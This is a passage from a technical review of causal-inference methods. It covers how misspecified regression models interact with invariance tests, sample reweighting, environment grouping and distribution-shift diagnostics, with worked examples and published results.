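
1. Regress $Y$ on $X_S$ and keep the residuals.
2. Regress $E$ on $X_S$, which estimates the probability $\pi(x)$ that an observation with inputs $x$ comes from environment 1, and keep those residuals too.
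3. Multiply the two residuals for each observation, average the products, divide by the standard error, and compare the result with a normal distribution.

The second step is what makes the test tolerant. If the mechanism is invariant and the fitted function is $f$, the residual of $Y$ is $\varepsilon + m(X) - f(X)$. Given $X$, the quantity $E - \pi(X)$ averages to zero, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m(X) - f(X))\,(E - \pi(X))\big] = 0$$

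however badly $f$ fits. The same holds if $f$ is right and the model for the environment is wrong. When both are slightly wrong, only the product of their errors matters. Shah and Peters prove that the test has the correct error rate in large samples if both regressions converge and the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$. It is enough, for example, that each shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

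In the quadratic example, the log-odds of the second environment are exactly $4x - 4$ when the samples are equally large. An analyst could therefore fit a misspecified straight line to $Y$ and a correctly specified logistic regression to $E$. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the line never converges to the curve, but a direct calculation shows that a 5% test rejects $X$ at most 5% of the time in large samples. Unequal sample sizes led the comparison of mean residuals to reject the true cause, but they don't cause that problem here because they only change the constant in the log-odds. In the simulated graph where linear ICP returns an effect of the target, the test would also accept $\{X_1\}$, which would keep the effect out of the output.

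Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023) build this idea into ICP in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*. Their method, TRAMICP, handles targets such as counts, categories and survival times through *transformation models*, a family that includes logistic and Cox regression. They prove that TRAMICP's covariance test has the correct error rate in large samples, uniformly over the distributions they allow, but the proof assumes a correct model for $Y$ given its causes.

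They also offer a Wald test, which adds the environment and its interactions to a linear model and checks whether the extra coefficients are zero. It tests directly for different intercepts and slopes, so it can give a wrong result when the mechanism is curved. In a simulation with a wavy effect and 300 observations, the Wald test rejected an invariant set too often, while the covariance test kept to its nominal rate. When the linear model was correct, the Wald test was more powerful.

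Tolerance reduces power in another way. The covariance test averages the difference between the two mechanisms over $x$ with weight $\pi(x)(1-\pi(x))$, which is close to zero outside the overlap, so the test misses changes there. Even within the overlap, changes can cancel. If $Y = X + \varepsilon$ in one environment and $Y = -X + \varepsilon$ in the other, and $X$ has the same symmetric distribution around zero in both, the average difference is zero and the test cannot detect the change.

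*The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (Lundborg, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents a test that can handle such cancellations. It tests whether the conditional mean of $Y$ depends on a variable, here the environment, given the other inputs. The method uses half of the data to estimate where and in which direction the environment changes the prediction, then uses the other half to test whether the residuals of $Y$ follow that pattern. In the example with opposite slopes, the first half would show that the difference changes sign at zero, and the second half would confirm it. Lundborg and colleagues prove that the test has the correct error rate if the chosen regressions predict well enough, which is again an assumption about the class.

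Other real datasets often give the same outcome as the fertility data. Kook and colleagues tried TRAMICP on roughly ten real datasets, and depending on the choice of environment, it often rejected every set of inputs or accepted every set, both of which make the output empty. They did find age and cancer to be plausible causes of survival time among 9,105 critically ill patients, with the number of other illnesses as the environment.

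## Keeping a linear model by reweighting or grouping the data

A wider predictor class reduces a test's power, and a flexible fit can still be too biased to use in one. An analyst can instead keep the linear model and weight the observations so that the inputs are no longer correlated. Another way to keep the linear model is to compare only environments with similar inputs, since a curve is nearly straight over a narrow range.

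### How an omitted term reaches the wrong coefficient

Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, start from a target that is linear apart from a bounded remainder:

$$Y = \beta_0 + X^\top\beta + b(X) + \varepsilon, \qquad |b(X)| \leq \delta.$$

*Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) uses the same form but splits the inputs into causes of the target and features with no effect on it. The omitted term depends only on the causes. Neither method requires knowing which inputs are causes or what the test data will look like, whereas Shimodaira's weighting requires a known target population.

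Least squares spreads the omitted term over the coefficients. With unlimited data, the error in the slopes is

$$\Delta\beta = \mathrm{Cov}(X)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, b(X)).$$

Shen and colleagues prove that its length is at most $\delta/\gamma$, where $\gamma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. For two inputs with variance 1 and a positive correlation $\rho$, that eigenvalue is $1-\rho$, so the bound is about $3.2\delta$ at a correlation of 0.9 and $10\delta$ at 0.99. When two inputs nearly always move together, their difference hardly varies, so a large coefficient on the difference adds little error in the training data. A small omitted term that correlates with the difference can produce such a coefficient, and the predictions then fail where the two inputs no longer move together.

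A leak can also occur without any linear correlation. Let $X_1$ be $-2$, 0 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and let $Y = X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_1^2 + \varepsilon$ with noise variance 0.5. A spurious feature $V$ is either 1 or $-1$ and has no effect on $Y$. In the training environment, $V = 1$ in 80% of cases when $X_1$ is $\pm 2$, but in only 20% when $X_1$ is 0. The best line is

$$1 + x_1 + 0.6\,v.$$

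$V$ gets a nonzero coefficient because it partly stands in for the missing squared term. Including $V$ lowers the mean squared error in training from 1.5 to 1.14. In an environment where $V$ follows the opposite pattern, which is again a pure covariate shift, the error rises to 2.58. The best line without $V$ has an error of 1.5 in both environments.

### Weights that separate the inputs

Shen and colleagues call their method the sample reweighted decorrelation operator (SRDO). It gives each observation the weight

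$$w(x) = \frac{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\cdots p(x_p)}{p(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_p)},$$

which is the density the inputs would have if they were independent, divided by their actual density. To estimate it, the method shuffles each column of the data separately, trains a classifier to tell shuffled rows from real ones, and converts the classifier's probabilities into odds. It then minimizes the weighted squared error $\sum_i w(x_i)(y_i - \beta_0 - x_i^\top\beta)^2$.

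In the example, the common combinations of $X_1$ and $V$ get a weight of 0.625 and the rare ones a weight of 2.5. In the weighted data, $V$ is independent of $X_1$, and hence of $X_1^2$, so the coefficient on $V$ drops from 0.6 to zero. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove the general result in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*. If the weights make all inputs independent and data are unlimited, an input that adds nothing to the conditional mean of $Y$ gets a coefficient of exactly zero, however curved the mechanism is.

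Decorrelated weighting regression (DWR), the method of Kuang and colleagues, learns the weights and the coefficients together:

$$\min_{W \geq 0,\ \beta}\ \sum_i W_i\,(Y_i - X_i^\top\beta)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \neq k} \mathrm{Cov}_W(X_j, X_k)^2 < \lambda_2,$$

with further limits on the size of the coefficients and the spread of the weights. The constraint concerns linear correlation only. In the example, $X_1$ and $V$ are already uncorrelated, because $V$ treats $-2$ and 2 alike, so the constraint does nothing to remove the false coefficient. Kuang and colleagues suggest including polynomial terms in the decorrelation, which would work here. But an analyst who thinks of $X_1^2$ could simply add it to the regression.

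The joint optimization can also make the weights depend on $Y$, because giving small weights to observations with large residuals lowers the objective. Such weights can distort the relationship they should preserve. The theory of Xu and colleagues covers only weights that are functions of the inputs.

### What the experiments found

Kuang and colleagues simulated a target equal to a linear function of its causes plus the product of three of them, and fitted linear models without the product. They created environments by selecting observations with a probability that depends on how closely a spurious feature matches the target's true conditional mean. This selection uses only the inputs, so the mechanism stays fixed. A bias rate $r$ sets the strength of the match, and a negative rate reverses the correlation. They trained in one environment and tested in many, with rates from $-3$ to 3. The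 table gives the root mean squared error averaged over the test environments, with the standard deviation across environments in brackets, for 2,000 training observations.

| Training data | Ordinary regression | DWR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 inputs, $r = 1.5$ | 0.486 (0.058) | 0.476 (0.010) |
| 10 inputs, $r = 1.7$ | 0.514 (0.090) | 0.473 (0.012) |
| 10 inputs, $r = 2.0$ | 0.568 (0.144) | 0.476 (0.008) |
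| 40 inputs, $r = 1.5$ | 0.532 (0.138) | 0.490 (0.073) |

The main gain is stability. At $r = 1.7$, the error in the coefficients of the spurious features also fell from 0.332 to 0.077. With 40 inputs, it fell only from 0.661 to 0.606. Ordinary regression did better in test environments with $r$ above 1.3, where the spurious correlation resembled the one in training, so its average performance depends on how many test environments reverse the correlation.

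The simulation by Shen and colleagues is harder to interpret because the mechanism itself seems to have changed between datasets. They drew ten normal inputs in five correlated pairs. With 1,000 observations and a correlation of 0.9, SRDO reduced the average error across test sets from 1.476 to 1.225 and its standard deviation from 0.213 to 0.065. With 500 observations, the average did not improve. Their omitted term is $b(X) = Xv$, where $v$ is the direction in which the inputs vary least, and a linear model can represent that. If the term had stayed the same in the test data, ordinary regression would have had an error close to 1, the noise level, on every test set. Its error was much larger, which suggests that $v$ changed between datasets. That fits the paper's premise that only the linear part is stable.

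Both groups also used real data. Kuang and colleagues predicted particulate air pollution from weather measurements in ten US states, training on one state and using four to choose settings. Their method did worse than the baselines in states where the weather was similar to the training state's, and better in the states where it differed most. Shen and colleagues predicted house prices in King County, Washington, from 16 features. They trained on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and tested on six construction periods up to 2015. SRDO did about as well as the other methods in the first two periods and clearly better in the later four. On WeChat advertising data, SRDO was trained on users in their twenties and showed a moderate gain in older age groups. These results suggest that weighting helps when the inputs shift a lot, but no one knows whether the mechanism stayed fixed in these applications.

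Xu and colleagues used the weighted regression to select inputs, then trained a neural network on the five best, which avoids a misspecified final model. In their simulations with 10,000 observations, SRDO and DWR found the causes more reliably than standard selection methods. DWR failed when a random neural network generated part of the target and the spurious correlation was strong, while SRDO did much better.

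### The costs of weighting

Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, which *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) measures with Kish's formula, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. In the example with $V$, 1,000 weighted observations carry about as much information as 640 unweighted ones. If $V$ followed its pattern in 99% of cases instead of 80%, they would carry about as much as 40. At 100%, some combinations of the inputs would never occur, and no weights could make the inputs independent. The theorem of Xu and colleagues excludes this case by assuming a positive density at every combination of values. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* lets the analyst set a minimum effective sample size in exchange for accepting some remaining correlation.

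Shen and colleagues express the trade-off in a bound on the total coefficient error,

$$O\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\tilde\gamma}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}}{\tilde\gamma\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\tilde\gamma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue after weighting and $\sigma$ is the noise level. Weighting raises $\tilde\gamma$, which shrinks the first term, but also raises $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. More data reduces only the second term.

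SRDO and DWR also break the correlations among the causes, which uses up data without removing any spurious feature. According to *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022), both therefore need an enormous sample when the causes are strongly correlated. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates this case with a correlation of 0.9 among the causes, and also tries averaging ten sets of weights, each learned from a different random start.

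| Average error across test sets | 1,000 observations | 15,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.393 | 0.382 |
| DWR | 0.600 | 0.391 |
| DWR, averaged weights | 0.507 | 0.375 |
| SRDO | 0.405 | 0.428 |
| SRDO, averaged weights | 0.392 | 0.418 |

Even with 15,000 observations, only DWR with averaged weights beat ordinary regression on average error, and only slightly. Both methods still gave steadier errors across test sets. Averaging mattered more when Yu and colleagues fitted a neural network that was too small for the true function. With 15,000 observations, the plain network's error was 0.221. SRDO raised it to 0.244, and averaged weights lowered it to 0.163.

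Another limit is that the weighted slope on a true cause still depends on how that cause is distributed. Suppose that in a second environment $X_1$ is 0, 2 or 4 instead of $-2$, 0 or 2. Weighting within each environment removes $V$ from both fitted lines, but the slopes on $X_1$ are 1 and 3, just as in the unweighted quadratic example. Weighting both environments to a common distribution of $X_1$ would make the slopes equal, which can also serve as a test of the mechanism. The weighted slope on a true cause can even be zero, as it would be in the first environment if the mechanism were $\tfrac{1}{2}X_1^2$ alone. Xu and colleagues therefore prove only that *some* choice of independence weights gives each relevant input a non-zero coefficient.

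Weighting also doesn't remove effects of the target from the model. Kuang and colleagues assume that the spurious features are independent of $Y$ given its causes, which an effect of $Y$ violates. In the introductory chain from $X_1$ to $Y$ to $X_2$, the mean of $Y$ given both inputs is linear, so weights that depend only on the inputs don't change the large coefficient on $X_2$ in large samples.

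### Grouping environments with similar inputs

Grouping leaves the observations unweighted and requires only environments in the same group to share a regression line. In the quadratic example with normal inputs, the slope is $1 + \mu$, so environments centred at 0 and 0.1 have slopes of 1 and 1.1. A test would need about 3,500 observations per environment to detect that difference 80% of the time. An analyst with four environments, centred at 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, could require invariance within each close pair and allow the two pairs to have different lines.

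*Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) introduces P-IRM, a version of IRM that keeps the original objective but applies the invariance constraint only within a chosen group of environments. The "partitioning" variant also trains only on that group, while the "conditioning" variant trains on all environments.

Their stated motive is concept drift, where the mechanism itself changes, rather than misspecification. In their example, $Y = X_1 + cX_2 + \varepsilon$, where $c$ is 1 in some environments and $-1$ in others, and $X_3$ is an effect of $Y$. Ordinary IRM has to discard $X_2$ along with $X_3$. Within a group of environments that share the same $c$, IRM can keep $X_2$ and still discard $X_3$.

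A fixed curve can produce the same pattern. For example, the mechanism could contain $\tfrac{1}{2}X_2^2$ instead of $cX_2$, with $X_2$ normally distributed with the same variance everywhere, but with mean 1 in some environments and $-1$ in others. The best-fitting lines have slopes of 1 and $-1$ on $X_2$ and equal intercepts. P-IRM would help in either case, but for different reasons. If the cause is curvature, the analyst can form the groups from the inputs alone, and a new environment with mean 0 belongs to neither group.

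Choraria and colleagues tested P-IRM on house prices with a linear model and 32 features. They treated each decade of construction as an environment, trained on houses built from 1910 to 1970, and tested on those built from 1970 to 2010.

| Method | Training decades | Average squared error | Error in the worst test decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| Ordinary training | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
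| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| P-IRM, partitioning | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |
| P-IRM, conditioning | 1930–1970 | 0.490 | 1.035 |

Most of the improvement in average error comes from leaving out the oldest houses, since ordinary training on the same four decades does almost as well. The invariance constraint helps more in the worst decade. Choraria and colleagues attribute the result to changes over time in what determines prices. An unchanged but curved price function would also fit these figures if newer houses fell on a different part of the curve.

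Goddard and Xiang also use the term "partial invariance", but they don't group environments. Their method targets a changing mechanism, not misspecification, and relies on an effect of $Y$ whose mechanism stays fixed. Suppose that at some value of the other inputs this effect averages 3 when $Y$ is in class 1 and 1 when $Y$ is in class 2. If it averages 2.5 at that value in an unlabelled test environment, the probability of class 1 there must be 0.75. The method therefore doesn't need a model for $Y$ that holds across environments. But it still needs a good model of how the effect depends on $Y$ and the other inputs, and a straight line could fit that relationship poorly when those inputs shift.

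### A separate line in each environment

The finest grouping makes each environment its own group. Mey and Castro (2024), in *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models*, let the coefficients differ between environments and require only that the noise in $Y$ has the same distribution in all of them. For each candidate set of inputs, their method, L-ICP, fits a linear regression in every environment, divides the smallest sum of squared residuals by the largest, and rejects the set if the ratio is too small to be due to chance. Like ICP, it outputs the intersection of the accepted sets.

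L-ICP is again meant mainly for mechanisms that differ between environments, such as when a risk factor's effect depends on the quality of a country's health care. In simulations with 100 environments and changing coefficients, ICP missed at least one cause in 96.7% of runs and L-ICP in 3.3%. A further proposed use is approximating a nonlinear system locally.

L-ICP does well on the earlier quadratic examples. With inputs centred at 0 and 2, the residual variance is 0.625 in both environments, so L-ICP accepts the cause although the slopes are 1 and 3. It also succeeds on the simulated graph where linear ICP returned an effect of the target. There it accepts $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and rejects the other two sets, which leaves the true cause. (These calculations assume an intercept in each local model and plenty of data.)

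L-ICP's success depends on the inputs having the same variance in both environments. If the variance of $X_1$ doubles in the second environment, the linear model fits worse there and its residual variance rises to 1.0. On the same simulated graph, L-ICP then rejects $\{X_1\}$. It still accepts $\{X_1, X_2\}$, because $Y$ is exactly linear in those two inputs together and the residual variance stays at 0.25, so it returns $X_2$, an effect of $Y$, as a cause. Unlike ordinary ICP, L-ICP also does not test for changes in slope, so a spurious feature whose slope changes sign passes if it predicts equally well in both environments.

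### When environments are too alike

When environments are similar, the misfit is smaller, but comparing them may no longer reveal spurious features. Both effects appear when the quadratic mechanism is given a second input that is an effect of the target, $X_2 = Y + \eta$, where $\eta$ has variance 0.5. In the first environment, $X_1$ is centred at 0. The table shows how much each input's slope changes in a second environment when that input is fitted alone.

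| Second environment | Change in slope on $X_1$ | Change in slope on $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ centred at 2 | 2.00 | 0.22 |
| $X_1$ centred at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| $X_1$ centred at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| $X_1$ centred at 0, variance of $\eta$ doubled | 0 | −0.16 |

As the centres move closer together, both changes shrink at about the same rate, so the cause gets little advantage over the effect. Grouping works in the last row because the causes have the same distribution in both environments while something else differs. An analyst who doesn't know the causes can't easily choose such a pair of environments. Matching on all inputs would put these two in different groups because the variance of $X_2$ differs, and the comparison that exposes $X_2$ would be lost.

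Choraria and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which adding environments leaves fewer features that are invariant across all of them. Their theorem also requires enough variety within a group, which takes more than $d - r + d/r$ environments for $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$. For 32 inputs and rank 2, that is more than 46, whereas the group in the house-price experiment had four. They concede that this worst-case requirement is infeasible and expect far fewer environments to be enough in practice.

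Mey and Castro saw both sides of the trade-off in one experiment. They simulated a noisy five-variable Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, and an unrelated random walk. They cut each series into intervals, treated these as environments, and used L-ICP to look for the causes of each variable's next value. With very short intervals, L-ICP accepted most sets of inputs, so their intersection, which is the method's output, was empty. With long intervals, the linear approximation failed and L-ICP accepted no set, so the output was again empty. L-ICP tended to return a non-empty set only when the intervals were between 15 and 35 steps long.

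Mey and Castro chose 25 steps and repeated the simulation 500 times. L-ICP missed one true connection and reported three false ones, which they attribute to misspecification. PCMCI, a method designed for time series, also missed one but reported only one false connection, although they had used the true graph to choose its threshold.

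## Telling a misfitting model from a changed mechanism

Mey and Castro could attribute their three false connections to misspecification because they knew the Lorenz equations that generated their data. An analyst with real data sees only that the fitted models differ between environments, or that a method has returned an odd result. The table shows what happened in the earlier cases.

| Case | Class wrong? | Causes shifted? | Result |
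|---|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to a curve, ICP comparing slopes | Yes | Yes | Rejects the only cause |
| Simulated graph with two parents, linear ICP | Yes | Yes | Rejects the parents, accepts an indirect cause |
| Simulated graph with an effect of the target, linear ICP | Yes | Yes | Rejects the cause, accepts a set that includes the effect |
| IRMv1 over straight lines | Yes | Yes | Ranks the effect above the cause; collapses to nearly zero when strict |
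| V-REx over straight lines, three environments | Yes | Yes | Ranks the effect above the cause |
| Colored MNIST with shifted digits | Not in the strict sense | Yes | IRM never beats chance at small $p$, probably for other reasons |
| Light tunnel, linear FAIR | Yes | No | The two angles are invisible |
| Light tunnel with rotated polarizers (calculated) | Yes | Yes | Rejects the angle |
| Fertility, nonlinear ICP | Unknown | Probably | Accepts three sets with no input in common |
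| Linear model with independence weights | Yes | Yes | Drops the spurious feature, but the slopes on the cause still differ |

The result alone isn't enough to distinguish a misfitting model from a changed mechanism, as the two tunnel rows show. In every row with two yeses, it was possible to tell that the mechanism had not changed because it was known in advance. Without that knowledge, the analyst needs checks that come out differently in the two cases.

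### Weighting both environments to the same inputs

If the same mechanism produced both datasets, their best-fitting lines differ only because their input distributions do. Giving both datasets the same input distribution should then remove the difference. This turns Buja and colleagues' definition of well-specification into a test an analyst can run.

In the quadratic example, the inputs are centred at 0 and 2, and the fitted slopes are 1 and 3. Weighting the first environment by $e^{2x-1}$ and the second by $e^{3-2x}$ moves both input distributions to a normal centred at 1, and the best line is then $-0.25 + 2x$ in each. If the mechanism had instead changed from $Y = 0.25 + X + \varepsilon$ to $Y = -1.75 + 3X + \varepsilon$, the unweighted lines would be the same. But weighting would leave the slopes at 1 and 3, because a correctly specified line doesn't depend on the input distribution.

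The choice of common distribution greatly affects precision. Reweighting each environment halfway toward the other leaves an effective sample size of $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%, of the original. Reweighting one environment all the way to the other leaves it with $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%.

A better target comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. If $p$ and $q$ are the two input densities, they use the *shared distribution*

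$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)},$$

which is large only where both environments have plenty of data. With equal sample sizes, the weight of an observation is simply the probability, given its inputs, that it came from the *other* environment. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can estimate this, and no weight exceeds 1.

In the example, the shared distribution is also symmetric around 1, so both slopes are again 2, but the effective sample rises to about 23%. Precision improves by more than this rise implies. With 200 observations per environment, the large-sample standard error of the difference between the weighted slopes falls from about 1.2 with the normal target to about 0.37 with the shared distribution.

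Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the test compares only the best lines. Suppose the second environment's mechanism gained an extra term $(x-1)^2 - 0.5$. Under the normal target centred at 1, this term averages to zero and is uncorrelated with $x$, so both lines stay the same and the test misses a real change. With a target centred at 0.5, the slopes would differ by 1 and the test would detect the change. Trying more than one common distribution is therefore worthwhile.

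For ICP, the weights should depend only on the candidate set under test. On the simulated graph where linear ICP returned an effect of the target, weighting by $X_1$ makes the two lines fitted on $X_1$ agree. The test would then usually accept $\{X_1\}$, so the intersection of accepted sets would exclude the effect.

### A flexible pooled model

Another check is to fit a flexible model to the pooled data and test whether the environment still helps to predict the target. Heinze-Deml and colleagues already use this check in their residual tests.

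For the quadratic example, an analyst could fit

$$Y = a + \beta x + \gamma x^2 + E\,(c + \delta x) + \text{noise},$$

where $E$ is 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. One unchanged curve gives $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$. The two linear mechanisms give $\gamma = 0$ and $\delta = 2$. With 200 observations per environment, the standard error of $\delta$ is about 0.22, so the two explanations are easy to tell apart.

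This version assumes that any curvature is quadratic and the same in both environments. Tests of the whole conditional distribution assume less about its shape, though *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) notes that few exist. *Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025) uses the fact that, under covariate shift, the ratio of the two joint densities of $(X, Y)$ depends only on $x$. If the ratio also varies with $y$, the conditional distribution has changed. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) tests separately for changes in the inputs, in the target, and in each given the other, with statistics that make the sizes of the shifts comparable. All of these tests need some assumption about the mechanism, and a biased flexible fit can still cause a false alarm.

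### Fit within each environment

Before comparing environments, an analyst can check whether the model fits each one separately, as the yeast study did with its goodness-of-fit check. This is useful because a change between environments cannot cause a misfit within one of them.

In the quadratic example with 200 observations, adding a squared term to the regression in the first environment gives a coefficient of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.07. This is clear evidence of a curve, but it doesn't show whether the curve accounts for the different slopes. To check that, the analyst can extrapolate the quadratic from the first environment, where the mean is 0, to the second, where it is 2. The predicted slope there is 3, with a standard error of about 0.29, which matches the slope of the line fitted in the second environment. If the prediction had been 1.5, curvature would have explained only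 part of the difference.

A good fit proves much less, as the polarizer between 15° and 75° and the three-value logistic example have shown.

### Why overlap decides what the data can show

All these checks require the two environments' inputs to overlap. Suppose instead that the first environment's inputs all lie in a set $A$ and the second's in a disjoint set $B$. Whatever the two conditional distributions are, a single mechanism can follow the first on $A$ and the second on $B$. Data from this unchanged mechanism have exactly the same distribution as data from a mechanism that switched from the first conditional to the second, so any test rejects equally often in both cases, however large the sample.

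The combined rule can be an ordinary function. The lines $0.25 + x$ and $-1.75 + 3x$ meet at $x = 1$. If the first environment had only inputs below 1 and the second only inputs above 1, a single mechanism with a kink at 1 would match both lines exactly. If there is a gap between the two ranges of inputs, a smooth curve can join the lines, so even assuming smoothness isn't enough to tell whether the mechanism changed. A stronger assumption can be enough, for example that the mechanism is quadratic, but then the answer depends on that assumption.

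With normal inputs, the overlap never vanishes, but it can be too small to use. In the quadratic example, about 7.9% of each environment's inputs lie on the other environment's side of 1, or about 16 of 200 observations. If the variance of $X$ is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the share falls to about four in a million. The standard error of $\delta$ in the pooled regression then rises from 0.22 to 2.0, which is as large as the difference the regression is supposed to detect.

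### Splitting a loss in accuracy

People who deploy a model often notice the problem as a drop in accuracy at a new site. Cai and colleagues developed their shared distribution to divide such a drop into parts. Let $P$ be the training environment and $Q$ the new one, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss at input $x$ in each. The total increase in loss is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs, } P \text{ to } S} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{conditional}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs, } S \text{ to } Q},$$

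where $\mathbb{E}_S$ averages over the shared distribution. If $Y$ given $X$ is the same in both environments, the model's average loss at any given $x$ is also the same, however badly the model fits. The conditional part is then zero, and the whole effect of the misfit shows up in the two parts for the inputs.

Cai and colleagues tried this on US census data by predicting whether a person has a job.

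| Change from training to target | Inputs, $P$ to $S$ | Conditional | Inputs, $S$ to $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people up to 25, to everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Mostly people up to 25, to everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost. The method identified the right kind of shift each time, and the remedy depended on the kind of shift. In the last row, reweighting the training data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. The training data for the model limited to people up to 25 included nobody older to reweight, so Cai and colleagues refitted it with data from all ages, and accuracy rose from 66% to 73%.

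The split is less informative when the overlap is small. For example, suppose the line $0.25 + x$ is trained where $x$ has mean 0 and used where $x$ has mean 2, with squared error as the loss. Its error rises by 6 whether one curve produced all the data or the mechanism changed from one line to the other.

| What happened | Inputs, $P$ to $S$ | Conditional | Inputs, $S$ to $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
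| One unchanged curve | 0.26 | 0 | 5.74 |
| Two different lines | 0 | 0.90 | 5.10 |

The conditional part is zero only for the unchanged curve, as it should be. But even when the mechanism changed, the method attributes 85% of the damage to the shift in inputs, because most of the damage occurs at inputs that are rare in the first environment. A clearly non-zero conditional part is therefore good evidence that the conditional distribution changed, but its size can greatly understate the effect of that change.

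Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the same split to XGBoost, a flexible ensemble of decision trees, on tabular data such as census and traffic records. In 87.2% of the 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, the conditional part made up over half of the loss. When they deliberately shifted only the age distribution, the method assigned none of the 11.2-point loss to the conditional part.

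So conditional distributions often change in tabular data, and an analyst shouldn't assume that every failure of invariance comes from misfit. But the 169 pairs were selected for large losses, so they provide little evidence about how often a linear model's *coefficients* differ only because of curvature. That can happen while the model's accuracy within each environment stays the same.

Liu and colleagues also ran the weighting test with trees instead of lines. They weighted both environments to the shared distribution, refitted the best model in each, and looked for the inputs where the two refitted models disagreed most. When they predicted whether a person earns more than \$50,000 in California and Puerto Rico, the models disagreed most about college-educated people in occupations such as management, business and education. An analyst could start looking for the reason in that group.

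### When the best model drifts

Researchers who study data streams face the same question when they compare time periods. They call a change in the inputs *virtual drift* and a change in the conditional distribution *real drift*. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) adds *model drift*, which means that no single model in the class comes close to the best achievable loss in both periods.

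They prove that for yes-or-no targets and squared error, model drift and real drift coincide if the class can approximate every continuous function. For decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, virtual drift alone therefore cannot cause model drift. For linear regression and support vector machines it can. (The guarantee for trees presupposes trees large enough to approximate anything, not a tree with a few fixed steps.)

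Their counterexample uses two inputs between −1 and 1. The class is positive when both inputs have the same sign and negative otherwise. In the first period $X_1$ is always negative, so the best rule predicts the positive class when $X_2$ is negative. In the second period $X_1$ is always positive, so the best rule predicts it when $X_2$ is positive. Each rule is linear and makes no errors in its own period, so checking the fit within each period would reveal no problem. The two periods share no inputs, except on the boundary, so no test could show that the labelling rule had stayed the same.

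Many monitoring systems track only the current model's loss. Hinder and colleagues show that this can mislead, because more noise raises the loss without changing the best model, and the best model can change without the loss rising if the problem has also become easier. If the lowest achievable loss stays constant, a rise in the current model's loss does mean that retraining will help. That condition holds in the quadratic example, where retraining helps even though the mechanism hasn't changed. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) also describes the link between loss, model adaptation and real drift as vague and heavily dependent on the model class.

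Hinder and colleagues combined data from two periods that differed only in their inputs and trained several kinds of model on the result. Decision trees and nearest neighbours gained the most from the extra data, while naive Bayes, the perceptron and the linear support vector machine did not benefit. These results suggest another practical sign of misfit, which is that pooling helps a flexible model but not a linear one. If pooling hurts both, a changed conditional distribution is more likely.

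### Missing causes

Even a clear verdict that $Y$ given the inputs has changed doesn't mean that the mechanism has. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, describe the main rival explanation, a cause that nobody recorded. Let $C_s$ be the observed causes and $U$ the unobserved ones. Then

$$P_e(Y \mid C_s) = \int P(Y \mid C_s, U)\; P_e(U \mid C_s)\, dU.$$

The first factor is the mechanism and stays fixed. The second can differ between environments, and then so does the left-hand side.

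In their example, $Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y$ and $X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$, where all the terms on the right are independent and normal with variance 1. Nobody observes $C_1$, whose mean $\mu_e$ depends on the environment. The other terms have mean zero. The two conditional means are

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid C_2] = C_2 + \mu_e, \qquad \mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid C_2, X] = \tfrac{1}{2}(3C_2 + X + \mu_e).$$

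Both move with $\mu_e$, and no other set of observed inputs is invariant. The linear model is exactly right in every environment, so using a richer model class changes nothing, and the intercepts still differ after weighting to common inputs. Every check described so far would indicate a changed mechanism, although the equation for $Y$ is the same in every environment.

ICP would return nothing here, which avoids a false claim. Heinze-Deml and colleagues cite an argument that missing variables generally leave no invariant model, so the method stays conservative. But an empty answer can make predictions worse. Zuo and Wang show that predicting with the overall mean gives a higher error than using $C_2$ alone in every environment of their example. In their bike-sharing study, an invariance-based method was also left with only an intercept.

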